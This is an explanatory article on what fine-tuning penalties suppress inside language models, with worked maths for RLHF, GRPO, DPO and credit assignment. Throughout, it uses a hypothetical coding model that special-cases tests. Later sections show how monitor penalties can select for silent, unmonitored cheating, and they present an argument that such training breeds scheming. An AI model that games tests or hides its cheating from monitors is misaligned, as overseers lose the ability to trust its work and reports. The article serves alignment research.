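# What a penalty suppresses inside a language model during fine-tuning

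## What a penalty is and what it might weaken

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Much of this training raises the probability of responses that the trainers want. A penalty is any training signal that lowers the probability of a response, such as a negative score, a below-average grade or the losing place in a comparison.

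Trainers choose which response to penalise but not which part of the network changes. A single update can alter billions of numbers, and a low score does not show which computation was at fault. Researchers still disagree about what the penalty weakens. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues list three accounts from the existing literature: forgetting, regularisation (a restraint on the rest of the training), and target shaping, in which making one answer less likely steers the model towards particular others.

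### A model that special-cases its tests

Suppose a programmer asks a coding model for a function that returns the number of days between two dates, and supplies three tests. One test spans a leap year and keeps failing. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, the model writes that it will return 366 whenever the inputs match that test, and it then writes code that does this. All three tests pass, but the function is still wrong for other pairs of dates that span 29 February. A reviewer notices the special case in the code and gives the response a low score.

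This trick is called special-casing. The code checks whether it is being run on a particular test and returns a different result for that test. Special-casing is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a real counterpart to the date example. An agent had to make all the unit tests pass in a partly implemented code repository. GPT-4o monitored the agent's chain of thought, and in one experiment the researchers lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged an intention to cheat. The monitor in that experiment received only the reasoning, so the agent's statement of that intention triggered the penalty, whereas in the date example the code triggers it.

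### From text to weights

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training lowers the top logit from 2 to 1, they become about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The other two tokens become more likely even though their logits have not changed.

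The weights are the numbers that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from a particular text. If the network contains a plan to return 366 before the model writes it down, that plan is a pattern of activations, and the weights produce that pattern whenever similar text comes in.

The model can be viewed as a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. Halving the probability of any ten tokens makes the response about a thousand times less likely, whether those tokens are in the announcement or in the code.

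Training reduces a single number, the loss. The gradient gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and an optimiser moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a penalised response, the loss falls as the response becomes less probable, so the update changes every weight that influenced its tokens, and the gradient determines each weight's share of the change.

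### Where the penalty comes from

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic procedure of the method, known as RLHF. The trainers start with a model that can follow instructions. They collect human comparisons between responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. The model under training then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts their probabilities according to their advantage, which is how much better or worse each response did than a baseline. A response with a positive score still incurs a penalty if the baseline is higher. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, a further network supplies a separate baseline for each token.

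Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run. For code, the check is often a set of unit tests, with a reward of 1 if all pass and 0 if any fails. Under that rule alone, the special-cased date function would get a reward of 1, and training would strengthen the trick. Penalising the trick requires another check, such as tests the model cannot see.

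GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for such training, samples several responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of four attempts at the date function are honest and earn 1, and the fourth is special-cased and earns 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The cheating response then has an advantage of about −1.73, and each honest one about +0.58. GRPO applies the −1.73 to every token of the cheating response, including the sentence describing the trick, the branch that returns 366, and the harmless line that imports the date library. If all four attempts had cheated and earned 0, every advantage would be zero and there would be no penalty.

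Preference training can also do without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It penalizes the rejected response, even if another model wrote it. The loss falls as the chosen response's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's, with each measured against a reference model. If a pair contrasts an honest date function with the special-cased one, the responses will differ in the announcement, the code and incidental wording, and the update acts on all of these differences. Some unlearning methods, which aim to remove particular knowledge from a model, use only the penalty. Negative preference optimization, for instance, trains on undesirable responses with no preferred alternative.

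### The charge for drifting

Most RLHF runs also charge the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually a saved copy from before this stage of training. The size of the drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The quantity to maximise becomes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β sets the price of drifting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the KL charge spreads over the tokens. Each token costs roughly β times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the reference. If the reference gave a token a probability of 0.01 and the policy now gives it 0.20, the difference is ln 20, or about 3.0. With β at 0.1 the token costs 0.3.

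Lambert derives the policy that would be optimal under this objective:

policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × exp(reward / β)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. With β at 0.5, taking one point off a response's reward makes it about 7.4 times less likely relative to other responses, but its probability never reaches zero.

The KL term gives only limited protection against side effects. It compares output probabilities on the training prompts, so an ability that those prompts don't require can decay without increasing the penalty. Dropping a behaviour also adds little to the penalty. If the reference model gave a response a probability of 10 per cent, and the policy stops producing it while keeping all other responses in proportion, the divergence is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Many training runs for reasoning models omit the term.

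### Four possible results

Suppose 40 of every 100 responses announced the 366 trick before the penalty, and 2 do afterwards. At least four different changes could cause that drop.

The penalty may have weakened the computation that produces the cheating. The model's activations represented that a test was failing, that the test required 366, and that a branch in the code could return that number. If training has weakened the weights behind those steps, the model can no longer cheat this way, whether or not anyone reads its reasoning.

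The penalty may have weakened only the announcement. The announcement's tokens received the same penalty as the rest, and the code may not depend on them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) notes that the cheats in its own test settings are simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, so a model may or may not mention them. A branch that returns 366 is about as simple as those cheats.

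Related abilities may have suffered instead. The penalised response also contained honest work, such as opening the test file and reading the expected values. Networks store many features in overlapping directions of their activations (superposition), so an update against one feature can damage another. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) analyse an extreme case in *Hidden, Not Deleted*. If two features point in opposite directions along one axis, any linear edit that removes one also removes the other. This kind of damage is collateral suppression. A model that can no longer read test files would special-case less often but would also be a worse programmer.

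Or the cheating computation may still run, but behind a gate that keeps it from affecting the output. In the small network that Samanta and colleagues study, lowering a bias is enough to do this. Each output is a score plus a bias, with negative values set to zero. If the score for some feature is 0.6 and training lowers the bias from 0 to −1, the output drops from 0.6 to 0. The score is still 0.6, so restoring the bias would restore the output.

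A real update could do some of each. The training objective doesn't determine which changes occur, because the reward, the preference gap and the KL term depend on the weights only through the model's output probabilities. Two networks that give the same probabilities on the training prompts have the same loss, even if they differ internally. Counting announcements doesn't distinguish the four cases either, since the count falls from 40 to 2 in all of them.

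### Telling the results apart

Other measurements would come out differently:

| What weakened | Cheating rate, judged from the code | Share of cheats that the reasoning mentions | Honest use of test files | Internal signal of the trick | Return under brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheating computation | Falls | No particular change | Intact | Weak | Slow |
| Only the announcement | Steady | Falls | Intact | Strong | Cheating never left |
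| Related abilities | May fall | No particular change | Falls | May weaken, along with signals for test contents | Cheating and test-reading may return together |
| Only the route to the output (a gate) | Falls | Few cheats left to judge | Intact | Strong | Fast |

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built the coding tasks in *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often models cheat without relying on the models' own accounts. They altered existing tests to contradict the written specification, for instance by changing the expected value of f(2) from 4 to 5, and instructed the models to put the specification first. No honest solution can pass these tests, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. The method misses failed attempts to cheat because it counts them the same as honest refusals. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses held-out tasks from this benchmark to compare models before and after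 training.

On ordinary tasks, the measured rate of cheating depends on the denominator. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts confirmed cheats as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. If the denominator were all attempts, a model that failed every test would appear perfectly honest, and a penalty that damages coding ability could look like a success. It therefore helps to report honest passes per attempt alongside the cheating share, as *hacktrace* (2026) does.

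Researchers need to measure separately how often a model mentions its cheating, counting only responses in which they already know it cheated. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), the researchers use an exploitable evaluator to supply the reward and audit the solutions with a strict evaluator not used in training. They then check whether the reasoning discloses the confirmed hacks.

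Researchers can use probes and ablations to study the network's internals. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from the activations, such as whether the code about to appear will special-case a test. If a probe still succeeds after the penalty, the information is still there, though the network may no longer use it. If the probe fails, the information may still be there, because a more flexible probe might find it. In an ablation, researchers remove or zero a component and record what changes. If cheating returns when a component is gone, that component was probably helping to block it. Samanta and colleagues require that the restored output respond when the feature is present and stay low when it is absent. Without this control, an edit that raises the output everywhere could be mistaken for a recovery.

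A relearning test retrains the model briefly and measures how fast the behaviour comes back. Special-casing may be easy for any model to learn, so the speed means little without a comparison. The natural control is a similar model that never cheated. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) raises the more basic objection that retraining changes the weights and so in effect tests a new model. It instead tries to recover the lost knowledge by changing only the prompt.

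Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) take several of these measurements on the same models in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They train small models on an artificial grammar, then continue training them on sequences that omit some of its rules. They track how often the models use the omitted rules when generating text, how the models represent those rules internally, and whether they can still use the rules to predict what comes next. The training applies no explicit penalty, so the experimental design is more likely to apply to penalised models than the findings are.

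Few experiments fill in the whole table. Records of output probabilities show which tokens became more or less likely, but not what happened to the computation behind them. Inspecting the internals can distinguish a gate from a real loss, most clearly in networks small enough to trace. Recovery tests after unlearning measure how much knowledge retraining or a better prompt can still bring back. With a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a known fault, the experimenters at least know what there was to remove. Experiments on penalised reasoning can compare how often a model cheats with how often it mentions cheating. Animal experiments offer a comparison from outside machine learning, both in whether an extinguished response returns and in eligibility traces, the fading marks of recent activity that determine which synapses a later reward will change. Self-report is the hardest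 case because, when training makes a model stop describing an internal state, researchers have no faulty date function to check the description against and must rely on the activations.

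## How a training update distributes blame

A penalty changes the weights through the same short calculation, whichever of the four results it leads to. The calculation turns one score for a whole response into a separate change for every weight.

### From one score to many changes

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and R(y) for that response's score. The average score is

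J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y)

The trainer needs ∇J, the gradient of J. The sum covers every possible response, which is far too many to list. But the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π equals π ∇log π, and

∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x)

This is an average over the responses the policy actually produces. A trainer can estimate it by sampling a few responses, multiplying each one's score by its ∇log π, and taking the mean. Subtracting a baseline b from every score leaves the average where it was, because Σ π ∇log π is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. The baseline only reduces the noise. Since R − b is the advantage A, one sampled response changes the weights by

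Δθ = η A ∇log π(y | x)

where θ stands for all the weights and η is the step size. A negative advantage moves the weights in the direction that makes the sampled response less likely.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of rules REINFORCE. Every unit in the network receives the same score, and each weight's update multiplies that score by the weight's "characteristic eligibility", the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that weight. Williams proved that the update, averaged over many samples, never points away from higher expected reward, though any single update may.

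The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update is also

Δθ = η A Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

The same A multiplies every term in the sum, so when A is negative, the update pushes down the probability of every token in the response, whatever that token contributed. Williams described the version for longer episodes as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times" and found it especially slow to learn.

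Training can still tell some tokens apart by averaging over responses. In the previous section's group of four date functions, the three honest responses each have an advantage of +0.58 and the special-cased one has −1.73. If all four open with the same line importing the date library, that line receives 3 × 0.58 − 1.73, which is zero apart from rounding. (The standard form of GRPO also divides each response's update by its length, so the cancellation is exact only for responses of equal length.) The branch that returns 366 and the sentence that announces the trick occur only in the penalised response, so nothing offsets the push against them. Over many samples, the update lowers the probability of whatever correlates with low scores, and a faithful announcement correlates with them as closely as the cheating code does.

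### The push on each token

The log-probability of a sampled token a is its logit minus the log of a sum over all tokens:

log p(a) = z_a − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Its derivative with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p(a). With respect to any other token's logit it is −p(i). A penalty of size 1 reverses both signs:

penalised token: Δz_a = −η (1 − p(a))

every other token: Δz_i = +η p(i)

Suppose the coding model is about to choose between four continuations, and treat each as a single token with its own logit. It special-cases the tests with probability 0.60, fixes the bug with 0.30, asks for help with 0.08 and writes gibberish with 0.02. With a step size of 1, penalising the special case lowers its logit by 0.40 and raises the others by 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Penalising the gibberish lowers its logit by 0.98 and raises the others by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08. Turning the logits back into probabilities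 gives:

| Continuation | Before | After penalising the special case | After penalising the gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-case the tests | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Fix the bug | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Ask for help | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Gibberish | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Penalizing the cheating works much as a trainer would hope. Most of the lost probability goes to the honest fix, because it was already the second most likely response. Penalizing the gibberish makes the cheating more common and the honest fix less common. The fix becomes less common even though its logit rises, because the cheating logit rises twice as much.

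For small steps, penalising token a makes another token i more likely when p(i) + p(a) is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is about 0.46 here. The special case has a probability of 0.60, so penalising it makes every alternative more likely. The gibberish has a probability of only 0.02, so when it is penalised, another token needs a probability above about 0.44 to gain. Only the special case, which is the cheating option, meets that threshold.

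A policy that trains on its own samples would write the gibberish one time in fifty, so it would seldom take this step. Preference training doesn't have this limit, because its rejected answers can be ones the model would almost never write. Later experiments measure where the probability goes in real models.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same pattern with one difference. Their loss uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm, which multiplies every push by the probability of the sampled token. With this loss, penalising the gibberish would raise the cheating only from 0.600 to 0.602. They also note that the factor 1 − p protects tokens the model is nearly sure of. A closing bracket with a probability of 0.99 loses only 0.01 from its logit, so penalising a bad response has little effect on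 the ordinary grammar in it. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on penalties alone, its single-try accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2 to 75.7 per cent, compared with 76.3 for GRPO. Penalties can improve accuracy this much only if the model already gives reasonable probability to correct alternatives.

### The same push in GRPO and DPO

In symbols, with r for the group's rewards, the GRPO advantage of response i is

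A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

GRPO then maximises, for each token, the smaller of two quantities:

min( ρ A_i , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response, and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. At the start of a batch, ρ is 1 and the gradient is A ∇log π, as before. For a penalised token, the gradient becomes zero once ρ drops below 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2, a token whose probability began at 0.60 contributes no gradient of its own below 0.48 until the model writes a new batch. Its probability may still keep falling, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

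DPO has no score to multiply. For one pair of responses its loss is −log σ(u), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) and

u = β [ log( π(chosen) / ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / ref(rejected) ) ]

with ref standing for the reference model. Differentiating gives the update

Δθ = η β σ(−u) [ ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ]

The second term in the brackets is an ordinary penalty on the rejected response, scaled by β σ(−u). The weight σ(−u) starts at 0.5, when the policy and the reference model are identical. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.12 for a pair whose log-probability gap has moved by 20 in the right direction, and rises to 0.88 if the gap has moved by 20 in the wrong direction. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs the model still ranks badly.

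The weight differs between pairs but is the same for every token within a pair. If the honest and the special-cased date functions begin with identical text, the two gradients cancel exactly up to the first token that differs. After that point the contexts differ, and the update lowers the probability of every remaining token in the rejected response, including wording that also appears in the chosen one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, notes that a DPO-trained model has an implicit estimate of each token's value, in the ratio between the token's probability under that model and its probability under the reference model. That estimate is hard to extract and is a product of the training.

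### From tokens to weights

Inside the network, each layer computes its outputs as weighted sums of its inputs. The weight from input j to output i changes by

ΔW_ij = η × error_i × activity_j

A unit's error is the amount by which the training objective would rise if the unit's output rose slightly. At the last layer, the errors are the token pushes derived above. For earlier layers, backpropagation computes each unit's error by multiplying the error of every unit it feeds by the connecting weight and adding the results. Williams covers networks in which the hidden units are deterministic and only the output is random. Language models have this structure because chance enters only when the model picks a token.

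A small example shows which parts of the network the rule changes. Three hidden units feed the logit for "special-case the tests", which has an error of −0.40 after the penalty. For simplicity, the units have no connections to the other three continuations yet, the step size is 1, and a unit that is off passes no error back.

| Hidden unit | Activity | Link to the penalised logit | Link after the update | Error sent back to the unit |
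|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This test expects 366" | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| "The date library is imported" | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| "The input is a web page" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The import unit was active but had no effect on the penalised token, so it receives no error and the weights that compute it stay the same. An active computation that doesn't influence the penalised tokens therefore gets no direct blame. The unit's outgoing link still changes, from 0 to −0.4, because the rule multiplies the error at the receiving unit by the import unit's activity, whether or not that activity affected the token. Importing the date library will now slightly inhibit special-casing.

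The update weakens the link from the expected-value unit to the cheating. The error of −0.8 also reduces the weights that produce the unit, in proportion to how active their inputs were, so a single step weakens both the computation and its route to the output. How much each weakens relative to the other depends on the size of the link. If the link had been 0.1 instead of 2, the error sent back would have been only −0.04, while the link would have dropped to −0.3. The computation would have barely changed, but its connection to the output would now oppose its effect, which is the start of a gate. This is one step in a toy network, but the same rule applies to a layer of a real model.

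Honest debugging also depends on knowing that a test expects 366. The same weights drive that unit in both cases, so the penalty weakens it for every prompt that activates its inputs. The calculation does not account for a unit's other uses. Only further training examples that rely on the unit can push its weights back up, so collateral suppression depends heavily on what else is in the training data.

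In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the same weights process every token position, and attention lets later positions read the activations of earlier ones. The error at a penalised token travels back through attention to those earlier positions. A penalty on the code alone therefore changes how the network processes the reasoning before it, although it does not directly penalise writing that reasoning. Common optimisers also rescale each weight's gradient and carry over part of earlier steps, so the final weight changes are not exactly proportional to the current gradient.

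### Which step was at fault

A uniform penalty gets cruder as responses get longer. Zhang cites an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics, and about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns for software agents in one study. In a 64-turn run, one wrong tool call at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that search for information. A failed search can contain several steps that found useful evidence, and training on the outcome penalises these as heavily as the mistake that spoiled the answer.

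Reinforcement learning has several older tools for assigning credit over time. The simplest is discounting, which gives a reward less weight the further it lies in the future:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a penalty of −1 at the end, a token 100 steps earlier receives about −0.37 and one 500 steps earlier about −0.007. Discounting works if recent steps matter most. In the date example, the model settles on the trick in its reasoning, before it writes any code, but discounting would put most of the penalty on the last lines of the function.

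Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses predictions instead. A critic, such as PPO's baseline network, estimates the value V of each partial response, meaning the score it can expect to end with. The TD error measures how much the prediction changed at each step:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

where s_t is the text so far. If the expected score falls sharply at some step, that step receives most of the blame. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO uses, adds up the present TD error and later ones with fading weights:

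A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the update bases each step's blame only on the immediate change in the critic's prediction. This gives steady estimates, but they are wrong wherever the critic is wrong. At 1, the update bases each step's blame on everything that follows, which makes the estimates less dependent on the critic but much noisier.

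Suppose hidden tests give the special-cased date function a reward of 0, and the critic's predictions before the four steps are 0.75, 0.75, 0.15 and 0.05. With γ at 1, the advantages are:

| Step | TD error (λ = 0) | GAE, λ = 0.5 | GAE, λ = 1 | One baseline for the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the tests | 0 | −0.33 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Writes that it will return 366 | −0.60 | −0.66 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
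| Writes the branch | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| Closes the function | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.75 |

At λ = 0, the harmless step of reading the tests gets no penalty, and an honest step that raised the critic's prediction would be reinforced even inside a failed response. But most of the penalty falls on the model's announcement of the cheating branch. TD errors locate the step at which failure became predictable, and the critic already predicts failure by the time the model writes the branch, so the branch itself receives a sixth as much penalty as the announcement. If the model would have written the same branch without announcing it, a good critic therefore directs most of the penalty at reporting the cheating.

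### Eligibility traces

GAE looks forward from each step to errors that come later. An eligibility trace produces the same total by looking back. For each weight, the algorithm keeps a running record of recent gradients:

e(t) = γλ e(t − 1) + ∇log π(y_t)

When a TD error arrives, each weight changes by η δ_t e(t), where e(t) is the algorithmic counterpart of the traces at synapses. In the example with λ at 0.5, the announcement receives −0.60 immediately, −0.05 one step later and about −0.01 at the end, for the total of −0.66 in the table.

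The original algorithm, TD(λ), trains the critic, so its trace stores gradients of the predicted value. The version in DTU Compute's *Lecture 12 handout* (2025) uses a table of states. Each visit to a state adds 1 to its trace. Each TD error changes the value of every state with a trace above zero, and the algorithm then multiplies every trace by γλ. When λ is 0, only the current state's value changes.

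Updates that use eligibility traces need TD errors, which come from a critic, and GRPO has no critic. In *GRPO-λ*, Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) list reasons why critics are hard to train for language models: the reward is a single bit at the end of a long text, the critic starts out far less capable than the policy it evaluates, and it takes up a lot of memory. They prove that the GAE update can be rewritten as a trace over the log-probabilities of past tokens, then replace the TD error at every step with GRPO's group advantage.

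That substitution removes most of the information a trace could give about which tokens were at fault. If every step has the same A, the total weight on a token is 1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …, with one term for itself and one for each token after it. With γλ at 0.99, a token followed by 100 others gets about 64 times the weight of the last token. The weights depend only on position, and every token in a penalised response still gets a push of the same sign.

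Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and tested them on five benchmarks. The smallest gain in average accuracy was from 33.4 to 34.6 per cent, and the largest was from 14.2 to 20.0. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 42.9 to 45.1. These gains are weak evidence about the effects of penalties, because the training almost removed penalties. Large negative advantages can act as "a destructive force on model parameters", so the researchers replaced every advantage below −0.1 with −0.1. The special-cased date function's advantage would have changed from −1.73 to −0.1, while the honest responses would have kept their +0.58. Even so, the models drifted further from the reference model than under GRPO.

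Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, tested GRPO-λ without that limit and found that its advantage over plain GRPO became unreliable. It did better on a 4-billion-parameter model but worse on models of 1.7 and 8 billion. They attribute part of the problem to clipping. The trace multiplies many tokens' probability ratios together, so the product crosses the clipping threshold more often, and the update then loses the gradient for all of those tokens.

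Their own method, S-trace, leaves each token's ordinary GRPO update alone and adds a trace on top. The added credit uses the probability ratio of the later token, so it can reach an earlier token whose own gradient has been clipped. It goes only to the fifth of tokens at which the model was least certain what to write next:

e(t) = ω_t ∇log π(y_t) + γλ e(t − 1)

where ω_t is 1 for the selected tokens and 0 for the rest. Choosing tokens by uncertainty matters. On the 4-billion-parameter model S-trace solved 64.7 per cent of problems within 16 attempts, against 61.1 when the researchers picked the tokens at random. Compared with GRPO, the gain was 6.2 points on that model and 1.8 on the smallest. On the 8-billion-parameter model, S-trace had the better average over three hard benchmarks, 49.2 to 46.6, but on one of them, AIME24, GRPO won by 69.6 to 58.6.

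S-trace would select the coding model's choice between options with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, because the model is uncertain there. After enough training on a flawed reward, the model might special-case with a probability of 0.99, and the same decision would then look like routine text. Uncertainty shows where the model could easily have chosen differently, which is not necessarily where the failure was caused. S-trace also uses a single advantage for the whole response, so the tokens it selects in a penalised response receive extra blame.

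Some methods for agents assign credit to individual tool calls or turns. *TRACE* uses a frozen copy of the starting model to estimate how probable the correct answer is after each tool call, and rewards the call if that probability has risen. Useful searches can therefore earn positive credit even in a failed run. Tao and colleagues used it to raise a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a search benchmark from 7.2 before training to 35.6 after. The method requires a known correct answer, and any flaw in that target carries over into the rewards. A similar measure of progress towards passing the visible tests would reward the 366 trick. *ECHO* (2026) traces which earlier turns supplied the material in an agent's final context and credits those turns, but it does this only for runs that scored above average, so failed runs are not traced.

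### What the text can and cannot identify

Zhang surveys 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026 and examines when any such method measures the real effect of a step. Zhang defines this effect as the average difference in reward between taking the step and taking a stated alternative, from the same starting point and with the same procedure afterwards. The effect therefore depends on which alternative is chosen.

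The survey's positive result is that restarts can measure a step's effect. If an experimenter restores the exact state before a step, runs both the original step and an alternative, and lets each branch continue under the same rules, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of that effect. For the date function, the experimenter could stop the model just before it announces the trick, replace the announcement with a neutral sentence, and let the model continue many times. If the 366 branch appeared as often as it did after the announcement, the announcement would have had no effect on the cheating relative to the neutral sentence.

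Records of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to determine even whether an action deserves credit or blame, as a small counterexample from Zhang shows. An agent takes action 1 if a hidden coin lands heads and action 0 if it lands tails. The visible text is always the same and the reward is always 1. Suppose action 0 after heads would have earned 0, while every other combination earns 1. Averaged over the coin, action 1 is then better than action 0 by half a point. If the only combination that earns 0 is instead action 1 after tails, action 1 is worse by half a point. The logs are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the logs can distinguish them.

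For a single response, the visible text almost fully describes the model's state, because the same model given the same text computes nearly the same activations. Restarting from a prefix is therefore practical, though it takes a lot of compute. The VinePPO method does this during training, sampling several continuations from points along a response to estimate how promising each point is. Zhang warns that feeding text back in can still differ slightly from resuming the original computation, and advises experimenters to repeat identical branches to measure the noise. Restarting an agent is harder, because its results also depend on files, web pages and other programs that the transcript may not record. Scores from critics and from models acting as judges are predictions until someone checks them against real restarts.

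Even a perfect restart measures only how a piece of text affects the score, not which weights produced the text. So an update based on perfect token-level credit could still change two networks differently, even if their outputs are identical.

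## Which of several linked traits a penalty selects against

Researchers can answer part of the question without looking at weights, by tracking which kinds of response become more or less common. A response that cheats with a special-cased date function may also mention the cheating in its reasoning, and a monitor may catch it. The score applies to this whole combination of traits. Training makes high-scoring combinations more common, so each trait becomes more or less common along with the combinations that contain it.

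### Three strategies under one penalty

Suppose the coding model handles hard date tasks in three ways and earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests. Half of its attempts are honest, and 40 per cent of those pass, so honest attempts earn 0.4 on average. In 45 per cent of attempts, the model special-cases the tests and says so in its reasoning. In the other 5 per cent, it special-cases them silently. Cheating always passes, but a monitor that reads the reasoning subtracts 1.5 when it finds a mention of it. Announced cheating therefore earns −0.5, and silent cheating earns 1.0.

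The average reward is 0.025, which gives advantages of 0.375 for honest attempts, −0.525 for announced cheating and 0.975 for silent cheating. A simple model of a training step multiplies each share by e to the power of its advantage, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

new share = old share × exp(A) / Σ (old share × exp(A))

Before rescaling, the three products are 0.727, 0.266 and 0.133. Repeating the step with the same rewards gives:

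| Steps | Honest | Announced cheating | Silent cheating | All cheating | Silent share of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 65% | 24% | 12% | 35% | 33% |
| 2 | 68% | 10% | 22% | 32% | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 4% | 36% | 40% | 91% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.3% | 67% | 67% | 99.5% |

The penalty seems to work for the first two steps. Cheating becomes less common, and the monitor's count of cheats that mention the trick falls even faster. Then cheating increases again, because its average reward has risen above that of honest work. The average reward for cheating is 1 − 1.5m, where m is the share of cheats that mention the trick. At the start, m is 0.9 and the average reward is −0.35. After two steps, m is 0.31 and the average reward is 0.54.

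If the penalty applies to every cheat, announced or silent, both kinds earn a reward of −0.5. Cheating falls to 29 per cent after one step and to about 1 per cent after five. Silent cheats remain a tenth of all cheats because the reward no longer favours them over announced ones.

If a monitor also catches a random fraction q of the silent cheats, silent cheating earns 1 − 1.5q, which is less than honest work earns once q exceeds 0.4. With q at 0.5, five steps reduce cheating to about 5 per cent of attempts, though more than four fifths of the remaining cheats are silent. Raising the penalty from 1.5 points to 6 lowers the threshold for q from 0.4 to 0.1, but the size of the penalty makes no difference if the monitor never catches silent cheats.

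The KL penalty can stop this process partway, because the optimal policy under that penalty is the one the model reaches after 1/β steps. Training would settle at the one-step row of the table if β were 1, and at the five-step row if β were 0.2.

Silent cheating also has to occur before training can reinforce it. If it started at 0.05 per cent instead of 5 per cent, it would overtake honest work about eight steps later, and if it started at zero, it would never appear. An ordinary policy-gradient update takes longer to raise a rare strategy, because the model seldom samples it. The example treats the strategies as separate options, so it leaves out collateral suppression.

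### A penalty for lying and a penalty for being caught

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that learns the way brains do, argued in 2025 that a penalty for lying can be the same signal as a penalty for being caught lying. His argument concerns rewards that depend only on what an observer can see from outside, such as the model's text, its actions and their effects. He calls these rewards behaviourist and counts nearly all rewards used for language models among them.

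Byrnes assumes that a system learns to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it, and that no overseer catches every violation. Training then reinforces "follow the rule unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rule", because some violations are rewarded. Byrnes expects a capable system to learn such an exception easily, since game-playing programs already learn that Pac-Man's ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue. He also expects a system that plans ahead to look for new chances to escape notice, beyond those rewarded in training. The result would be scheming, in which a model acts cooperative but pursues other aims when it can do so undetected.

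The date example suggests that a penalty's effect depends heavily on which cheats the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor catches half of all silent cheats. If its misses are random, silent cheating earns an average of 0.25 and honesty earns 0.4. If it instead catches every silent cheat in Python and none in JavaScript, and half the tasks are in each language, a model that works honestly in Python and cheats silently in JavaScript averages 0.7. The detection rate is the same in both cases, but a model can exploit predictable misses.

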